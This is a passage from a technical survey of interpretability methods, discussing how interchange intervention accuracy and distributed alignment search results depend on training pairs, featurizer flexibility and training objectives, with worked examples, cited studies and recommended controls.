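Both views are right about some changes to the pairs. If the new pairs change which variables differ between base and source, as the two corruptions of the GPT-2 sentence do, the location can change without casting doubt on the original result. If they change only the wording, the labels or the language, as the new option labels do, and the causal model makes the same kind of prediction for both sets, the original result should hold for the new pairs too.

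The first view is risky because it can be used to excuse any failure. A researcher whose subspace fails on digit-labeled questions could always reply that digits pose a different question, even though the causal model for multiple choice doesn't distinguish letters from digits. The failure with digits is therefore evidence against the claim that the language model uses this subspace to represent position in multiple-choice questions generally. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about questions with letters. Language models can use different methods for different inputs, as with the three-number sums, so a failed transfer may show that a mechanism works only for some inputs rather than that no mechanism exists.

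A subspace can also transfer successfully to the test pairs when it holds a copied answer instead of the variable. This happens if copying the source's answer and transferring the variable would give the same output in both the training and test pairs. Changing the language of the sentences doesn't separate the two if the source's next word is the label in every language. The test pairs need to include cases where the two would give different outputs.

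### A train-by-test grid

The most direct way to measure dependence on the pairs is to train a subspace on each of several distributions of pairs and test every subspace on every distribution. The results form a grid with a row for each training distribution and a column for each test distribution. The diagonal contains the usual held-out scores, and the other cells measure transfer.

Columns can have different no-change scores, which makes raw values hard to compare. Let A(i, j) be the IIA of a subspace trained on distribution i and tested on distribution j, and let N(j) be the no-change score of distribution j. Then

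relative transfer = (A(i, j) − N(j)) / (A(j, j) − N(j))

Suppose that on digit pairs, a subspace trained on letters scores 60 percent, a subspace trained on digits scores 90 percent, and changing nothing scores 33 percent. The relative transfer from letters to digits is (60 − 33)/(90 − 33), or 47 percent. This ratio means little if the subspace trained on the same kind of pairs as the test barely beats the no-change score.

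Raw scores remain useful because a score below the no-change level can show what information a subspace holds. Matched pairs always change the carry but keep the tens digits of the addends. For the carry, a frozen subspace should score roughly these percentages on matched pairs and on random pairs.

| What the subspace holds | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 100 | 100 |
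| The tens digit of the answer | 100 | About 10 |
| Nothing relevant | 0 | About 50 |

On random pairs, a copied tens digit matches the predicted one only about one time in ten. If a subspace trained on matched pairs scored near 10 percent there, that would be clearer evidence that the tens digit is being copied than a failed search on random pairs is.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) reports a grid close to this design. The paper studies whether a model keeps using the pronoun that a text has given a person. In one prompt, a technician is "they", a customer mentioned later is "she", and the model must then supply the technician's pronoun. It might use the pronoun tied to the technician ("they"), the most recent pronoun ("she"), or the stereotypical one ("he"). The paper calls these mechanisms group binding, recency and stereotype.

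They used Boundless DAS to train a rotation for each of the three mechanisms and tested each one on three sets of 14,400 pairs. In each set, two of the mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source and the third predicts a different one. The table gives IIA in percent for three of the six models.

| Model | Rotation trained for | Binding and stereotype agree | Recency and stereotype agree | Binding and recency agree |
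|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Binding | 55 | 55 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Stereotype | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Recency | 68 | 49 | 32 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Binding | 26 | 51 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Stereotype | 14 | 70 | 70 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Recency | 99 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Binding | 32 | 34 | 94 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Stereotype | 39 | 37 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Recency | 90 | 78 | 53 |

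In Gemma-2, the recency rotation scores 99 percent on one set and 0 on another. Its success depends almost entirely on the pairs, so it would be misleading to call the subspace mediocre because its average is 37 percent. In Qwen-2.5, the binding and stereotype rotations do well on the same set and poorly on the other two, while recency follows a different pattern. Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding and stereotype overlap and that recency is distinct. The evidence for overlap is weaker in Gemma-2, where the binding and stereotype rotations differ by 26 points on one set.

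The rows of this grid represent different mechanisms, not the same variable with different training pairs. A low score may therefore mean that a rotation captures a different variable, not that it fails to transfer. In some models the rotations also come from different layers, and the paper is inconsistent about which. For OLMo-2 7B, one table lists the best layers for binding, stereotype and recency as 14, 14 and 16, while another uses layers 8, 6 and 0. The grid is better evidence that the rotations behave differently than that the mechanisms are in different layers.

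Every row should use the same variable, labeling rule, number of directions and amount of training, so that only the pairs differ. Running several random seeds per row would show how much the scores vary when the distribution stays the same. Researchers should also compute the grid at a fixed site and then repeat the search for the best site on each distribution, because a single grid built from each row's best layer mixes differences in site with differences in the directions found there.

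This takes a moderate amount of compute for small models. Muratore and Mathis needed 52 to 96 training runs to search every layer and candidate position for one variable in one model, and their whole project took about 200 GPU-hours. Using three distributions would triple the training runs, while the extra cells need only evaluation.

For option position, such a grid could use capital letters and digits as its two distributions, with the same kind of label in base and source. Each prompt would need to list the digits in random order, so that copying the source's digit doesn't give the predicted answer. The most useful new cell would be training and testing on digits at layer 17. A high score there would mean that the model uses this site for digit-labeled questions, but through different directions from those learned on letters. If the score were low there and high at another layer or token,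 the site itself would depend on the labels.

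## What a high score over a set of pairs can establish

If a subspace scores 100 percent on every set of pairs in a train-by-test grid, the language model has matched the causal model on all the pairs the researcher sampled. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) estimates how often the two would agree across the distributions those pairs came from. If 100 independent pairs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be up to 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With 1,000 pairs, the limit falls to 0.3 percent.

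Pairs are often not independent, because researchers reuse inputs. A hundred inputs make 9,900 ordered pairs, but each input appears in 198 of them, so one odd input can cause many failures. A confidence interval should therefore come from resampling the inputs instead of the pairs. Both the sample of pairs and the search for a subspace involve chance, but researchers typically report IIA without any measure of uncertainty, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes.

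More pairs reduce this error. They don't help when two explanations predict the same answer for every pair.

### Explanations that only a swap can separate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of such an ambiguity. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals the input. Three possible explanations are that the output depends on A alone, on B alone, or on both. The single-node explanations treat the other node as fixed at 0.

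In ordinary runs, all three explanations predict every output correctly. Preferring the simplest one rules out "both", the only correct explanation. Simplicity also gives no reason to choose A over B, since swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged.

Swapping the value of A distinguishes between the three explanations. The table gives the actual output after the swap and the output each explanation predicts.

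| Base | Source | Actual output | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first pair rules out B alone as the explanation, and the reversed pair rules out A alone. Testing only one direction would leave a wrong explanation that fits perfectly. The paper reaches the same conclusion by swapping a 1 into A and then into B.

If one of the candidate explanations is exactly right, adding a new kind of pair can rule out others that fit perfectly but can't add any, which is a reason to use a broad set of pairs. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which swaps will separate redundant pathways, and even when one causal model has a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), an incompatible model can score just as high.

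### Grouping inputs that can be exchanged

When IIA is below 100 percent, the failures may be scattered or may all involve one kind of input. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method to distinguish these cases. They sample inputs that the language model answers correctly and swap the chosen part of the state between every pair, in both directions. Two inputs count as interchangeable if each swap gives the answer the causal model predicts.

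The results form a graph in which each input is a point and a line joins each interchangeable pair. A program searches for large groups of inputs in which at least 98 percent of the possible lines exist. Finding the largest group exactly would take too long, so the program starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds others one at a time.

In one test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are statements about whether certain tokens in the prompt match. They deliberately began with a causal model whose only variable is the final answer. At a site before the last token, DAS found a direction with an IIA of about 78 percent.

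The groups suggested that this direction carries r instead of the answer. If p, q and r are independent and each is true half the time, swapping r alone should give these results:

| "p and q" in the base | "p and q" in the source | Share of pairs | Swaps that match the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 56% | 100% |
| True | True | 6% | 100% |
| False | True | 19% | 50% |
| True | False | 19% | 50% |

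The average is 81 percent, close to the observed score. All the failures come from pairs that disagree on "p and q", and half of those pairs fail, though the score alone could easily suggest a slightly noisy copy of the answer. Because of this pattern, Li and colleagues added "p and q" to the causal model as a variable. When they repeated the procedure on an early site for that variable, the variable split into p and q. They conclude that the network computes "(p and q) or r" rather than the logically equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)".

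In a second test, Gemma-2 2B read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled a particular container. The causal model had one variable, the position of the relevant sentence. Li and colleagues swapped the whole state at the last token in layer 15, and only 24 percent of pairs were interchangeable. The largest group consisted mostly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one. The causal model mostly failed for the sentences in the middle. An earlier study had found the same pattern by plotting accuracy against position, but the grouping recovered it without using position.

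High scores within a group need the same caution as any others. For the language of a city in Llama-3.1 8B, multi-task DAS scored only 14.3 percent on held-out pairs. The procedure found one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language clusters but has lost finer information. A simpler possibility is that the swap rarely changes anything. Two English-speaking cities share a language, so an intervention with no effect would also score close to 100 percent within that group. The logic task has the same problem within the group where "p and q" is true, because the answer there is always true.

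Groups can also form by chance. If each pair among 500 inputs had a 50 percent chance of being interchangeable, the largest group in which every pair was interchangeable would still contain about 13 inputs. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In the container task, a classifier that used only the sentence position selected inputs with an IIA of 90 percent, and one that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98 percent.

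### Featurizers that can fit almost any causal model

The featurizers in most of these experiments are linear, so they can only pick out directions in the hidden vector. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A featurizer could be a neural network of its own, as long as it has an inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the featurizer, any neural network can be matched perfectly to any causal model of its task. The theorem needs five assumptions:

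- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network's parts can be divided among the causal model's variables in an order that fits both.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions give the intuition. Because each hidden state belongs to only one input, a flexible enough featurizer can compute any variable's value from it, including variables the network itself never computes. After the swap, the featurizer's inverse can turn the new combination of values into a hidden state that produces the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting because the featurizer requires perfect information about the hidden states and the rest of the network.

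They then tested whether training can find such featurizers. One experiment reused the task from the original DAS study, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. With linear featurizers, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the variables were. With non-linear featurizers, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. Even when the network had random weights, the most flexible featurizer scored over 80 percent.

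The results for indirect object identification were more extreme. The causal model had one variable, whether the names followed the pattern ABAB or ABBA. In randomly initialized Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, non-linear featurizers scored 100 percent. In the largest model, an eight-layer featurizer scored nearly 100 percent throughout training, although the model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can solve the task.

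Linear featurizers scored close to 100 percent only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress, which is some reason to trust them more. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear featurizers, too, sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, and could not give a formal argument for preferring linear featurizers.

### Gains in the BlackboxNLP shared task

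In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition based on MIB, which made it a practical question whether a higher score is an improvement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two entries for locating causal variables, both from one team and both extending DAS. The first passed the features through a small neural network with non-linear functions, and the second used only a single non-linear function, tanh.

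The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means the organizers list no result.

| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Option position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |

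The gains for cities are large. The score for country rose by 15 points at the best layer, more than DAS had gained over a random subspace. The simpler entry did about as well as the more flexible one, so the extra network contributed little for cities. Tanh made no difference for the carry.

Arad and colleagues caution that expressive featurizers may learn a variable themselves instead of finding it in the language model, and they call for more controls. The results don't settle whether this happened. The featurizer didn't improve results for the carry, which is weak evidence against the worry, because a featurizer that could learn any variable should have improved those too. The organizers say that the small network was active only during training, so the intervention they scored may have been closer to an ordinary subspace swap than to the maps that Sutter and colleagues used.

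Held-out pairs can catch some of this overfitting, depending on what is new in them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing on indirect object identification, the non-linear featurizer scored poorly, apparently because it had learned something about particular names. Testing on new combinations of the same names would not have revealed this.

MIB's private test set for indirect objects contains new names and objects, but neither entry covered that task. Testing on new names only rules out a featurizer that depends on the old ones. It can't detect a rule that works for all names but that the language model doesn't use, or a confound that training and test pairs share, such as the tens digit in MIB's matched carry pairs.

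### When a part has more effect than the whole

Linear featurizers can also give misleading results if training optimizes too strongly for the predicted answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare learned subspaces with whole-state patching at the same site and on the same pairs, measuring how far each swap moves the log odds from the base's answer toward the source's. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect comes only from what the network computed at that site.

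Swapping a learned direction often moves the log odds further than swapping the whole state, even though the whole state contains that direction. A three-neuron hidden layer that Makelov and colleagues devised for a related argument shows how this can happen. For an input x, the neurons hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals x. The table gives the results, computed from these weights, of swaps with 1 as the base and 5 as the source.

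| Part swapped | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 1) | 3.67, 2.67, 3.67 | 9 |

Swapping the whole vector raises the output by 4. Swapping only its component along (1, 1, 1) raises it by 8, and swapping only the rest of the vector lowers it by 4. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove in general that, for small differences between the states, the effects of swapping a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping one part can therefore raise the output more than swapping the whole only if swapping the remaining parts lowers it.

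For a single direction d of length 1, the effect is approximately

effect = (d · Δ) × (d · w)

Here Δ is the source state minus the base state, and w is the gradient, which gives the change in output per unit change in each coordinate of the state. The first factor is how much the inputs differ along d, and the second is how strongly the later layers respond to a change along d. A direction that partly aligns with both Δ and w can score higher, whether or not it isolates a variable.

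Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on movie reviews to make Qwen2.5-0.5B switch between "great" and "terrible". They intervened on the state at the last token after the last layer, where patching the whole state amounts to replacing the entire input. Patching along the learned direction moved the log odds three times as far as patching the whole state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The pattern also appears in published results on CausalGym, where the typical DAS score is two to three times that of whole-state patching.

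The usual training loss helps to explain the excess. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target word becomes more probable, so training keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced it with the squared difference between the learned effect and the effect of replacing the whole input, which penalizes overshooting, and left the rest of DAS unchanged. At this last site, across fourteen models, the learned effect dropped from far above the whole-state effect to close to it. Since the pairs and the network were the same, most of the excess must have come from the objective.

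The results in earlier layers matter more for locating a variable. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most sites, including some where whole-state patching had no significant effect. Most of the difference came through attention, because the learned swap can make later tokens attend more to the swapped position than they did in the base run. A map of DAS effects can therefore include sites where the source's ordinary state has no measurable influence.

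IIA can hide the problem because a switch to the predicted answer counts as a success whether the margin is small or very large. If whole-state patching already succeeds on every pair, a direction with three times its effect also scores 100 percent.

The comparison also depends on the target. Tanyel and Ayvaz study tasks in which the target is the source's own next word, so copying the whole state is the right standard. For option position in multiple-choice questions, a whole-state swap can miss the target because it also copies the source's label, so DAS's higher score there is not by itself a sign of inflation.

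### The dispute over dormant pathways

The direction (1, 1, 0) in the three-neuron network has no excess, but it is suspicious for another reason. The first neuron varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is 0 for every input. A swap along (1, 1, 0) adds part of the difference in the first neuron to the second, so that difference can reach the output by a route that no ordinary run uses.

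Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that subspace interventions can produce "interpretability illusions", in which a dormant pathway makes a causally irrelevant part of the state look important. To detect them, they split a learned direction into a part that the next set of weights maps to zero and a part that affects the output of those weights. If swapping only the second part has much less effect than swapping the full direction, they call the result an illusion.

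Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject both the label and the test in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct answer in this network, also fails the test. Swapping the whole neuron gives 5, but swapping only its readable part gives 1.8.

That calculation depends on the length of the readable part, which the original code rescales to 1, according to Wu and colleagues. They write that rescaling should make their objection stronger, but working through the swap gives the opposite result, because the rescaled part produces exactly 5. The readable part of the suspicious direction, (1, 1, 0), also produces 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. The test therefore flags both directions or neither, so it still cannot separate them in this network, although not for the reason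 Wu and colleagues give.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the states real inputs produce occupy only part of the space of possible states, and that this part can include directions that have no effect on the next weights' output. They would therefore expect such cases to be common and regard them as facts about how a network represents information. They also question the evidence from real models. In GPT-2, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in the feedforward layers had an IIA between 0.0 and 4.2 percent, while the model answered 91.6 percent of the prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, the fraction by which the swap reduced the model's preference for the right name.

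The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from an explanation. Swapping (1, 1, 0) works perfectly for controlling the output, but it gives the wrong answer about what the network does in ordinary runs, where the second neuron plays no part. No choice of pairs can distinguish this swap from swapping the third neuron, because both give the source's number for every possible base and source and therefore have an IIA of 100 percent. The experimenter can separate them by also holding the second neuron at 0 after the swap. The third-neuron swap then still gives 5, while the (1, 1, 0) swap goes back to 1.

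### Swapped states outside the normal range

No input to the three-neuron network can produce the state (3, 2, 1). Interventions on larger models can also create states unlike any the model normally produces, because swapping a subspace combines parts of two hidden vectors. In work first released in 2025, Grant and colleagues showed that interventions can push states out of the normal range and activate hidden pathways. They propose an additional training loss that keeps the swapped states closer to natural ones.

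The choice of source affects this risk through the difference Δ. If the base and source states differ only within the swapped subspace, the swap reproduces the source's state exactly, so the new state at that site is natural. The more they differ outside that subspace, the more the new state mixes the two. But the closely matched sources that keep the state natural often can't distinguish a variable from a finished answer.

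Sometimes the intended combination does have a natural counterpart. In the multiple-choice example, moving the fourth position into a base labeled X, C, P and A should produce a hidden state similar to that of an ordinary question with those labels and the fourth option correct. The researcher can write that question, run the model on it and measure the distance between its hidden state and the swapped one. If that distance is much larger than the distance between two ordinary versions of the question, the swap has probably changed more than the position.

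Other variables have no such counterpart. No correct run of 17+25 has a carry of 0, and no real city is in both France and Asia. If the model also represents the digits or the country at that site, a successful swap of the carry or the continent must therefore create an inconsistent state. A loss that favors natural states could then work against the intended change. For these variables, it is more useful to check the model's response, for example whether it still gives the right ones digit or country.

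### Controls to report with the score

Since different errors can produce the same high IIA, a study needs several comparisons on the same pairs and at the same site.

| Control | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| No-change score | The predicted answer is often the base's own answer |
| Random subspaces of the same size | Disturbing the state is enough to produce some predicted answers |
| Whole-state patching | The learned effect is larger than the source's own state can produce |
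| Fresh pairs with new names or templates | The subspace fits particular training examples |

A study needs to compare its result with random subspaces as well as with the no-change score, because random subspaces can score higher than no change, as they did for the answer label in MIB. One random subspace could be unusually good or bad, so the study should report the average and spread of several. For the country attribute in Llama-3.1, DAS beats the random average by only 13 points at its best layer, while the best shared-task entry beats the random average by 28.

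For whole-state patching, the effect size is useful alongside the IIA. When the target is the source's own answer and the effect of a learned intervention is well above the whole-state effect, this suggests that the training objective has inflated the learned effect. Retraining with a loss that aims to match the whole-state effect shows how much of the excess remains. When the target differs from the source's answer, the researcher should also report how often each swap produces the source's answer, which shows whether whole-state patching failed by copying too much or by having no effect.

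Random subspaces don't test whether a flexible featurizer has learned the task, because nobody trains them. For that, the researcher can repeat the full search on copies of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of comparison and gives a simple test. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

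Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048 if none of them matches the real network's score. The twenty extra searches are feasible for a small model at one site but take a lot of compute across every layer. The random networks can't do the task, so the labels must come from the causal model, and the usual filter for correct answers can't apply. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on indirect objects, the non-linear featurizers would have failed this test because they also scored 100 percent on random networks.

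The researcher must not have used the fresh pairs to choose the layer, token position, subspace size or featurizer. The fresh pairs should also include the kinds of pair for which the main rival explanations predict different results. For the carry, this means including random sums as well as matched ones.
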